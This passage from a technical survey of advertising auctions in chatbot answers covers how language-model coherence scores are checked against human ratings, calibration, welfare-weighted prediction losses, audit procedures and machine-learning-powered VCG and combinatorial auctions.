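Xu and colleagues had no data from a working product, so they tested their coherence scores against human judgement. They took answers to seven typical chatbot prompts, from travel planning to coding, and marked 31 possible insertion points. At each point, 36 people rated how suitable advertisements from ten genres were on a scale from 1 to 5, which gave 310 combinations of genre and insertion point. They then compared each scoring method's ranking of the combinations with the ranking by average human rating, using Spearman's correlation,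 which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Methods based on sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, reached correlations of 0.27 to 0.31. Language models that rated each combination directly reached 0.55 to about 0.66. An embedding model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.31 and a language model of the same size scored 0.55, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

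GPT-5 agreed with the group average more closely than 29 of the 36 participants did, and about as well as the average of two randomly chosen people. Averaging more people's ratings improved the agreement substantially, but averaging several language models' ratings helped only a little. Xu and colleagues suspect that this is because the models' errors are less independent than people's.

Suitability differs from coherence. A hotel advertisement may suit a paragraph about hotels even if few readers want to book one. The correlation also pools all seven answers, whereas an auction compares placements within one answer. Some of the agreement could therefore come from differences between answers, for instance if almost any advertisement suits a travel plan better than a piece of code.

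### Why a good ranking is not enough

A rank correlation does not determine the coherence error e_C, because it ignores the sizes of the scores, which the auction multiplies by bids. Suppose an airline and a hotel compete for one slot. The airline gains 10 from a user with an airline intent, the hotel gains 15 from a user with a hotel intent, and neither gains from any other user. Two scoring methods put the genres in the correct order, but only one is calibrated.

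| Scores | Airlines | Hotels | Other | Airline's estimated value | Hotel's estimated value | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 6 | 4.5 | Airline |
| Miscalibrated | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 5 | 6.75 | Hotel |

Both methods have a perfect rank correlation with the true probabilities. The miscalibrated one has an e_C of 0.3 and loses 1.5 in welfare. A method that halved every true probability would have a larger e_C of 0.5, but would still choose the airline and lose no welfare.

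Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't yet apply to their prototype, because its scores aren't calibrated. They suggest fitting a function that turns ratings into probabilities once a platform has data on how users respond. *MLPlatt* (2026) describes such a method for click predictions. The method preserves the original ranking and works better when it takes context into account. A platform would still have to infer intents from clicks, since a user who ignores a hotel advertisement may want a different hotel.

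### Measuring errors by the welfare they cost

If an advertiser's value depends on clicks, an auditor can weight each prediction error by its effect on the auction. Hummel and McAfee derive the right weight for a single slot. Let v be an advertiser's value for a click, r its true click rate and r̂ the platform's prediction. Let z be the estimated value of its best rival, which varies between auctions with probability density g(z). If the rivals' estimates are right on average, the average welfare loss is

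∫ (z − vr) g(z) dz, from z = vr to z = vr̂.

The platform chooses wrongly only when the best rival's value, z, falls between the advertiser's true value and its estimated value. The loss is then the difference between z and the true value. Suppose a click is worth 2, the true click rate is 0.05 and the predicted rate is 0.06. The slot is worth 0.10 to the advertiser, but the platform estimates 0.12. If z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.20, the platform chooses wrongly in 10% of auctions and loses an average of 0.01 in each of those, or 0.001 per auction overall.

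When rival bids are spread evenly like this, the loss is proportional to the squared prediction error. Real rival bids tend to bunch, so an error causes the most loss where the bids are dense.

The auditor doesn't know r either, but Hummel and McAfee show that it can replace r with 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. This overstates the loss, because it compares the platform with one that knew every click in advance. But the overstatement is the same for any two prediction models tested on the same auctions, so the difference between their results is an unbiased estimate of the difference in welfare. The method requires click data, which the platform has only for advertisements it showed.

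Training a model to minimise this loss seems to improve welfare only slightly. Hummel and McAfee simulated prediction models that left out relevant features or had the wrong mathematical form. Training with this loss raised welfare in every case compared with standard training, but never by more than 0.14%. They also ran a live test on Google's AdSense, which uses a VCG auction, and treated bids as true values. Welfare rose by 0.03%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56% to 0.61%. They calculated that detecting such a small gain would take more than 400 times as much traffic. An audit of a smaller platform would therefore probably produce wide intervals.

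The loss may be more useful for evaluation than for training. In *Offline Evaluation of Response Prediction in Online Advertising Auctions*, Chapelle (2015) found that a measure designed for auctions predicted live test results better than standard accuracy measures did.

### Comparing advertisements in pairs

Hummel and McAfee's formula needs the distribution of rival bids. Lyu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Ranking Losses of Click-Through Rates Prediction for Welfare Maximization*, avoid this by comparing every pair of advertisements in an auction. Let y_i be 1 if the user clicks advertisement i and 0 otherwise. Their loss is

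Σ_i Σ_j (v_i y_i − v_j y_j) × [1 if v_i r̂_i ≤ v_j r̂_j, otherwise 0].

Let R be the average of this loss over possible clicks. For a single slot, Lyu and colleagues prove that

lost welfare ≤ R/2 + (1/4) Σ_i Σ_j |v_i r_i − v_j r_j|.

Pairs in the correct order cancel out of the right-hand side, leaving the total difference in true value across the pairs that the model puts in the wrong order.

In one of their examples, three advertisements have bids of 10, 2 and 0.5 and click rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, so showing them is worth 1, 0.8 and 0.45. Suppose the platform predicts a rate of 0.04 for the first and is right about the others. The first advertisement's estimated value is then 0.4, which puts it last. The bound adds the differences between its true value and the other two, 0.2 + 0.55 = 0.75, but the actual loss is only 0.2, because the second advertisement wins. The bound gets looser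 with more advertisements, since it also counts ranking mistakes among those with no chance of winning.

A simpler method would train the model to reproduce the observed order of bid times click. This fails because clicks are noisy. If clicks on the first and third advertisements are independent, a user clicks only the third 81% of the time, which makes the less valuable advertisement look better. Lyu and colleagues' loss gives the rare click on the first advertisement a weight of about 10, so the average is correct.

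Lyu and colleagues add a standard prediction loss because many payment rules need correct click rates, which a correct order doesn't guarantee. On a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, this combination, with some click labels replaced by another model's predictions, raised average welfare from 1.4448 to 1.4660, or about 1.5%. The resulting model was slightly worse than the original at telling clicked advertisements from unclicked ones, so an auditor using only that measure would have chosen the model with lower welfare. The dataset contains neither bids nor losing advertisements and doesn't identify the auctions, so Lyu and colleagues generated bids artificially and treated batches of advertisements as auctions. A real platform might therefore gain much less.

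Their theory extends to several slots only if all advertisers rank the slots in the same order. When they rank the slots differently, the allocation can be wrong even if the estimates order the advertisers correctly within each slot. In the three-advertiser example, the estimates correctly give the order A, B, C in slot 1 and A, C, B in slot 2. The auctioneer still loses 1, because the best allocation depends on how A's gain from moving between slots compares with B's and C's.

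### Testing the estimates that reach the auction

Calibration can deteriorate between the model and the auction. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, studied a Microsoft system that predicts whether an advertisement is relevant to a search. They judged relevance by a written standard instead of by clicks, so they could also check advertisements that no user had seen.

In two regions, the average difference between predicted and actual relevance was 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points when the scores left the model. After filtering, just before the auction, the average difference was 7.8 and 8.1 points, although the scores had not changed. Among advertisements with similar scores, those that passed the filters were less often relevant. This can happen even to a perfectly calibrated score if a filter uses information that helps predict relevance but isn't in the score.

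Somani and colleagues refitted the scores on advertisements that had passed the filters, which reduced the error before the auction by 60% and 71% in a live test. Click rates rose by 1% and 2%, and revenue didn't change measurably. But ad coverage fell by 3% and 9%, so total clicks may have fallen too, and the test doesn't establish that advertisers' total welfare increased.

### Learning about allocations that lost

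To measure the welfare gap, an auditor also needs to know what other allocations would have achieved. The usual method reweights logged results according to how likely the old and new rules were to produce them. This fails in an ordinary auction because the losers had no chance of being shown. Suppose the current rule gets 100 clicks in 1,000 auctions and a new rule would choose differently in 300 of them. The method counts the new rule's clicks only in the other 700, so its estimate cannot exceed 100. *Breaking Determinism* (Yeom, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) shows that the estimate for any new rule, however good, cannot exceed the current rule's result.

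They replace the missing probabilities with a modelled chance of winning, based on how rival scores vary. When checked against a two-week live test, their method correctly predicted the direction of changes in click rate 92% of the time. Knowing the direction is enough to decide whether to launch a model, but not to measure a gap.

Another option is to predict how users would have responded to the losing advertisements. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) analyse this approach for advertising at Meta. With enough data and a suitable model, the remaining error comes from placements that the logs barely cover. Malmir and colleagues recommend a live test if a new rule would use many such placements.

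Deliberate randomisation provides the missing data. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes an experiment that randomly varied the reserves for the main advertising positions on a search page. Predictions from the experiment closely matched direct measurements, and the randomisation was affordable, but uncertainty grew sharply for reserves outside the range tried.

### An audit procedure

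An auditor could combine these methods as follows:

1. Before looking at any results, define realised value, for example as the bid per click times the number of clicks.
2. Log the bids, the estimates for winners and losers, the model version, the allocation and the payments. Also keep a sample of the advertisements that filters removed.
3. In a small, randomly chosen share of auctions, pick an allocation at random, record its probability and charge nothing. Neither the choice nor the price may depend on bids, or advertisers could gain by misreporting.
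4. Compare estimated and realised values for the winners of ordinary auctions, grouped by genre, slot and size of bid. Hummel and McAfee show that a model trained for revenue tends to predict too many clicks for low bidders and too few for high bidders, so that pattern is a warning sign.
5. Use the random auctions to make the same comparison for placements that normally lose.
6. Report a range for the gap, along with the assumptions behind it.

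Suppose the auction between A, B and C recurs many times with the same values and estimates. In ordinary auctions, A in slot 1 turns out to be worth 10 on average, compared with an estimate of 11, and C in slot 2 is worth 4, compared with an estimate of 4.5. The total shortfall of 1.5 is not the welfare gap, because the platform tends to overestimate the winners' values even when it chooses well, and these data contain nothing about B.

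The auditor can still bound the gap by assuming a maximum error in the estimates for placements it hasn't observed. If those estimates are off by at most 1, B in slot 1 is worth at most 9 and A in slot 2 at most 6. No other allocation can then be worth more than 15, so the gap is between 0 and 1. If the estimates could be off by as much as 2, the upper bound on the gap would be 3.

The auditor can use data from random auctions instead of this assumption, but this requires a lot of traffic. Suppose the realised value of a placement has a standard deviation of 25, as it might if clicks are rare and valuable. To estimate the gap to within 0.5 with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 20,000 observations each of B in slot 1 and A in slot 2. Each placement appears in two of the six allocations, so this takes about 60,000 random auctions. If the platform randomises 1% of its auctions, it must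 run about 6 million auctions in total.

In this example, randomising 1% of auctions directly reduces welfare by only about 0.14%, because the six allocations are worth 12 on average, compared with 14 for the usual choice. With thousands of advertisers, most random allocations would be far worse, so the platform could draw only from advertisements on a suitable topic, as long as it selects them without using bids, or change one placement at a time.

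Selection can bias the auditor's own estimates too. If the auditor picks the allocation with the highest average in the random auctions, that average is likely to be too high. The auditor can instead use half of the random auctions to pick an allocation and the other half to estimate its value. That allocation may not be the true optimum, so this method tends to understate the gap, while using the highest average tends to overstate it. The two estimates give a reasonable range, which the auditor should widen to allow for sampling error.

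### What the logs leave out

Real conversations rarely repeat exactly, so the auditor has to group similar ones and can't detect unrecorded differences within a group. In the example of the two advertisers whose values for a slot switch between 10 and 2, the loss is 4 per auction. If nothing in the log distinguishes the two kinds of conversation, the auditor can't detect this loss from random auctions, however many the platform runs.

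Click data also don't show what a click is worth to an advertiser, and advertisers may misreport the sales figures that would show it. *Efficiency Guarantees from Data* (Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis, 2015) bounds an auction's inefficiency from bidding behaviour without estimating anyone's private value. On data from a sponsored search system, its bounds were much better than worst-case guarantees. The bounds rely on bidders acting strategically in their own interest, which is a strong assumption when advertisers know little about individual slots.

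Some losses do not appear in the auction data. An advertiser that stayed away left no bid, and a user who stopped trusting the chatbot may leave no click or complaint. The auditor would need separate evidence on both, such as surveys or a long-term comparison with users who see no advertisements.

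## Reducing the gap by asking and learning more

An auctioneer that finds a large welfare gap needs better estimates, and how to get them depends on what bidders know. Some bidders can't put a price on an outcome but can say which of two they prefer. Others learn an outcome's value only after experiencing it. Bidders on packages may be able to value any single package, but not millions of them. Researchers have designed a learning auction for each of these cases, though none keeps all the guarantees of VCG.

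### Learning from pairwise preferences

Households find it hard to put a dollar value on a colder bedroom, but they can say whether they would rather turn down the heating there or in the living room. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) build an auction from such answers. A grid operator needs households to adjust their electricity use by a fixed total and wants to minimise their combined discomfort. Because the adjustment is a burden, the operator pays households instead of charging them. Each household receives the lowest estimated total cost to the others if they had to make the full adjustment without it, minus the others' estimated total cost in the chosen allocation.

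The model treats a household's cost as a weighted sum of known features, such as the square of the energy adjustment in each room. Only the weights are private. The operator estimates them in four steps:

1. It chooses pairs of allocations for each household to compare.
2. The household says which allocation in each pair it prefers.
3. The operator finds the weights that make these answers most likely.
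4. It calculates the VCG allocation and payments from the estimated costs.

People don't always answer such questions consistently. Landolt and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, in which a household with cost c_i prefers allocation a to allocation a′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp[c_i(a) − c_i(a′)]).

If a costs the household $1 less than a′, it chooses a over a′ 73% of the time, and if a costs $3 less, 95% of the time. This inconsistency is useful because a household that always gave the same answer would reveal which allocation it preferred but not by how much.

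The operator must also know how noisy the answers are, since a household with high costs and erratic answers looks like one with low costs and reliable answers. Landolt and colleagues assume the operator knows this. If it doesn't, they suggest offering the household the same allocation with two different payments and seeing how often it picks the smaller payment.

The operator chooses the pairs by D-optimal design. Each comparison gives information about some combination of the weights, and the design finds the mix of comparisons that minimizes the largest uncertainty about any cost difference. With F features, the design needs at most F(F + 1)/2 different pairs, however many allocations exist, and the operator repeats these comparisons to average out the noise.

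Let ε bound the error in the estimated difference between a household's costs for any two allocations. Landolt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a household gains at most ε by lying, an honest household loses at most ε by taking part, and the total cost with n honest households is at most nε above the minimum. Apart from logarithmic factors, ε is proportional to F divided by the square root of the number of questions per household, so halving ε takes about four times as many questions.

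This limit has no factor of 2, unlike the earlier limit of 2d on gains from lying, because Landolt and colleagues bound the error in the difference between two allocations instead of allowing for an error of d in each. Only that difference matters when a household compares lying with honesty. The two limits can still be equal. If the operator estimates two costs at 6 when they are really 5 and 7, d is 1 but ε must be at least 2.

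An error that is the same for every allocation, however, adds to d but not to ε. Comparing allocations can never reveal such an error, so the participation guarantee needs a fixed reference point. Landolt and colleagues assume that some allocation costs the household nothing, such as one that leaves it out.

They tested the auction on simulated households, each with 15 possible allocations. One household answered as if its cost weights, which lay between 0.1 and 0.5, were higher or lower than they were. The table shows its largest gain across repeated runs after 1,000 questions. Under pay-as-bid, each household receives its own estimated cost.

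| Error in the weights the household pretends to have | Largest gain, pay-as-bid | Largest gain, VCG |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | 0.01 |
| +0.1 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| +0.2 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The largest gain from lying was 0.03 under VCG and 0.22 under pay-as-bid. This is encouraging, but the simulation tested only four simple lies, and its households followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The theorem covers every possible lie, but its guarantee is much weaker. With three features, costs of at most 1 and 95% confidence, its formula can give an ε of about 0.9 after 1,000 questions and still about 0.1 after 100,000.

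### Learning from repeated use

A cloud-computing customer may not know what a faster service is worth until it sees the effect on its business. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) studies auctions repeated many times with such customers. After each round, every bidder reports how well its allocation turned out. The results are noisy, and bidders may lie about them.

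The auctioneer alternates between exploring and running VCG auctions on its estimates. In each exploration phase, it gives every bidder every possible allocation once, free of charge. If exploring takes E rounds, cycle q also has about (5/6)E√q priced auction rounds. With ten bidders and one item, E is 10, so the first cycle has 10 free rounds and 8 priced ones, while the hundredth has 10 free rounds and 83 priced ones. Exploration takes up about 15% of all rounds after 100 cycles and less than 2% after 10,000.

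Keeping exploration separate from the priced rounds limits what a bidder can gain by lying. During exploration, reports can't change the allocation and bidders pay nothing. In the priced rounds, the reports from exploration act like bids in a VCG auction on estimates.

Kandasamy and colleagues track three totals over T rounds to measure how far the results fall short of an exact VCG auction. Welfare regret is the sum of the welfare gaps. The bidders' regret is how much less they earn than they would if the auctioneer knew their values, and the seller's regret is the same shortfall for the seller. VCG regret is the largest of the bidders' regret, the seller's regret and n times the welfare regret.

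Welfare regret alone does not measure errors in the payments. Suppose an exact VCG auction creates welfare of 10 in each round, of which the seller gets 6 and the bidders get 4. An auction that chose the same allocation but charged 7 would have no welfare regret, but the bidders' regret would grow by 1 per round.

Kandasamy and colleagues prove that no learning rule can do well on this measure in every case. Even if all bidders are honest, the worst-case VCG regret with n bidders is at least

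(n − 1)^(4/3) T^(2/3) / 50

once T is at least 128n. Their algorithm achieves the same T^(2/3) growth, apart from logarithmic factors and a larger dependence on n. The average regret per round therefore shrinks as 1/T^(1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

The payments make learning slow. With a single item, the auctioneer may soon be sure who should win. But the runner-up's value sets the price, and to learn that value the auctioneer has to keep giving the item to a bidder who should lose.

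A bidder's total gain from lying also grows at most as T^(2/3), so the average gain per round tends to zero, though this can take a very long time. For ten bidders, one item worth at most 1, and results with a standard deviation of 0.5, the upper limit on the average gain is still 0.41 per round after a million rounds. It takes a billion rounds to fall to 0.05.

The auctioneer can learn faster by also using reports from the priced rounds. In a simulation with ten bidders and 3,000 rounds, this lowered regret for the seller, for the bidders shown and for welfare. But a bidder's reports then influence what the auctioneer learns later. With ten bidders, the limit on what a bidder can gain by lying becomes about 62 times as large, and it holds only if the others report consistently, as honest bidders do. A bidder that already knows its values can avoid these problems by submitting them at the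 start. Truthful bidding is then exactly optimal for that bidder if the auctioneer learns only from the exploration phases.

The algorithm assumes that each bidder's average value for an allocation never changes. A chatbot platform sells slots in a different conversation each time, so it would have to learn how value depends on context. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (2026) studies a similar repeated auction, in which a buyer learns how valuable each producer is in each context. Its benchmark is a VCG auction run with those values known in advance.

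### Choosing which packages to ask about

Canada's 2014 spectrum auction offered 98 licences, which bidders could combine into more than 10^29 packages. Each bidder could submit at most 500 bids. The auction in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, which its designers Gianluca Brero, Benjamin Lubin and Sven Seuken call MLCA, uses machine learning to decide which packages are worth a question:

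1. It asks each bidder to value some random packages, typically about 50.
2. It fits a model to each bidder's answers and uses it to predict the bidder's value for every other package.
3. It finds the allocation with the highest predicted welfare and asks each bidder about the package it would receive.
4. It repeats the search with each bidder left out in turn, because the Clarke payments depend on those allocations too.
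5. It returns to step 2 until it reaches the limit on questions.
6. It chooses the best allocation made up of packages that bidders have valued, and calculates payments from the reported values.

The final step doesn't use predictions, so an honest bidder never pays more than it said the package was worth and can't lose by taking part. If the model overvalues a package, the auction wastes a question on it, but no bidder has to pay the predicted price.

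The model still affects welfare, because the auction can't choose a package it never asked about. Suppose that at some point in the auction the predictions are off by at most e_1 for each bidder's package in the allocation with the highest predicted welfare, and by at most e_2 for each bidder's package in the true optimum. With n honest bidders,

share of welfare lost ≤ n(e_1 + e_2) / W(x_W).

The argument resembles the one for the 2Kd bound, but only the errors in two allocations matter. The bound also holds for the predictions at every stage of the auction. After each search, the bidders answer questions about the allocation found, so if they answer honestly, the final choice is at least as good, even if the model later gets worse.

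MLCA gives up dominant-strategy truthfulness, because each answer affects the next question and the set of allocations available to the auction therefore depends on the reports. Suppose two items are for sale and each bidder answers only two questions. Bidder 1 values item A at 2, item B at 1.1 and both at 2. Bidder 2 values each item at 1 and both at 2. If bidder 1 honestly reports 1.1 for B, it never gets a question about A. It wins B for a price of 1 and gains 0.1. If it reports 0.9 instead, the model predicts that B should go to bidder 2, and bidder 1 gets a question about A. Bidder 1 then wins A for the same price and gains 1.

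This lie also raises total welfare from 2.1 to 3, because it leads to a better question. MLCA therefore lets bidders volunteer values for a few packages at the start, much as Nisan and Ronen's appeals let them suggest improvements openly.

Truthful bidding is an equilibrium under two further assumptions: a bidder's answers don't affect the best total the auction finds for the others, and the auction finds the true optimum when everyone is honest. The second assumption often fails in large auctions.

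As a test, the designers gave one simulated bidder information about its rivals that no real bidder would have. The bidder used this information to overstate its value for packages it wouldn't win, in order to divert the search from allocations that would raise its payment. None of the versions they tried produced a statistically significant gain, but the test could easily have missed a small one. In the largest market, a national bidder earned 1,859 on average when it bid truthfully and up to 1,883 when it lied, with standard errors of about 95.

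### Results in simulated spectrum auctions

The table compares MLCA with the combinatorial clock auction, which many governments have used to sell spectrum. In that auction, prices rise until demand no longer exceeds supply, and bidders then submit extra bids on packages of their choice. Efficiency is the welfare each auction achieves with honest bidders, as a share of the best possible welfare.

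| Simulated market | Items | Bidders | MLCA efficiency | Clock auction efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Synergy | 18 | 7 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Local Synergy | 18 | 6 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Multi-Region | 98 | 10 | 96.4% | 94.2% |

MLCA does slightly worse than the clock auction in the Local Synergy market. Most bidders there want only a small number of packages, so 500 extra bids let them describe almost everything they care about, and MLCA's model doesn't fit their preferences very well. However, the clock auction's score depends on bidders choosing those extra bids skilfully. If they only state their true values for packages they asked for while prices were rising, its efficiency falls to 91.0%. In the Multi-Region market, 500 bids cover a tiny fraction of what bidders want, and the model's predictions are more useful.

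A model with smaller errors doesn't necessarily lead to a better allocation. In a test on the Local Synergy market, *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* compared models trained on 200 random answers per bidder. The most accurate model had an average error of 11.5, but its best allocation was only 84.7% efficient because the solver couldn't find the optimum within a minute. A simpler model had an average error of 15.1 but reached 92.6% efficiency because the solver needed less than a second. An auctioneer choosing a proxy should therefore test it together with the solver.

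### Asking easier questions

Stating an exact value for a package can take a bidder a lot of work. *iMLCA* (Lubin, Seuken and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a telecoms company, which may need a multi-year business plan to value a set of licences, and its board's approval to reveal a figure close to its limit. In the paper's version of MLCA, bidders give a range instead and are asked to narrow it only where this might change the result. Efficiency in the Multi-Region market was 96.2%, not significantly different from MLCA's 96.4%, even though the average range at the end was still as wide as $59 to $100.

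The auction allocates and charges according to the lower ends of the ranges, so an honest bidder still can't lose by taking part. But revenue falls from 40.5% of the best possible welfare to 23.8%. Bidders have little reason to narrow their ranges for packages they would get only if a winner were absent, so using the lower ends makes the first term of that winner's Clarke payment too low.

*Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2024) combines value questions with price questions, which ask a bidder which package they would buy at given prices, as in a clock auction. Bidders find price questions easier, and the answers point to packages they want. But in some auctions, no number of price questions can guarantee much more than half of the best possible welfare. The paper's auction, MLHCA, therefore starts with 40 price questions, then asks up to 60 value questions.

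Switching between the two kinds of question can lower welfare. Suppose package X is worth 100 to a bidder, who chooses it at a price of 20. The auctioneer learns only that X is worth at least 20. If the bidder then reports a value of 30 for package Y, the auctioneer will choose Y over X and lose 70 of welfare. Soumalias and colleagues prevent this by first asking each bidder for the exact value of the package it is currently due to win. Without that question, efficiency in the Multi-Region market fell by 7.3 percentage points and took 20 more questions to recover.

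With 100 questions per bidder, MLHCA lost 4.8% of the best possible welfare in that market. The clock auction lost 7.5%. Among earlier learning auctions, the best one using value questions lost 7.8%, and the best one using price questions lost 6.7%, even when its bidders also reported up to 100 values. In the Local Synergy market, MLHCA lost only 0.04%. MLCA lost 3.6% in the Multi-Region market, but it needed 500 questions. The Multi-Region market imitates the Canadian auction, which raised $5.27 billion, so Soumalias and colleagues estimate that improving by two percentage points would be worth over $100 million.

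A bidder might also describe what it wants in ordinary language. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) uses language models to infer a bidder's preferences from a conversation and represent the bidder in the auction. This could save a lot of effort, but the reported value is then an estimate again. If that estimate is too high and the auction treats it as a bid, an honest bidder could pay too much.

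### What better information costs

More detailed categories quickly increase the work for bidders. A chatbot platform could learn advertisers' genre values from pairwise comparisons by treating the coherences as features. Landolt and colleagues' theorem requires more than F(F + 1)/2 questions, so each advertiser would have to answer at least 56 with 10 genres and 5,051 with 100. Stating 100 bids directly would be much less work for advertisers who know what to bid.

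Detailed answers also reveal private information. *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026) notes that financial institutions reveal information when they report their preferences over trades, which is a drawback beyond the effort of communicating. An advertiser's answers could similarly reveal its profit margins. If it expects the platform to use its answers to raise reserve prices later, it has a reason to understate its values now, even though it would have no reason to do so in a single VCG auction.

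Asking more questions also takes time. MLCA took 114 rounds in the Multi-Region market, and large clock auctions can also take more than 100. Sellers sometimes shorten clock auctions by raising prices by up to 10% per round, but this reduces efficiency. Researchers are still trying to make these auctions faster, as in *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Governments selling spectrum can wait weeks for a better allocation, but a chatbot platform has to fill its slots within seconds, so it can question advertisers only in advance.

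Exploration also reduces welfare, because the auctioneer chooses allocations that it expects to be worse. Kandasamy and colleagues' seller collects nothing during exploration rounds. In the repeated version of Landolt and colleagues' auction, the operator pays every household twice the highest possible cost for each comparison, so that no household loses by helping the operator learn.

The three-advertiser example shows how long it can take to recover the welfare lost in such experiments. The 60,000 random auctions needed to estimate the gap reliably would lose an average of 2 each, or 120,000 of welfare in total. Switching to the true optimum would then gain 1 per auction, so the platform would need another 120,000 auctions with the same advertisers and values to break even. It could break even sooner by testing only the true optimum, but it would have to know in advance which allocation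 that was.
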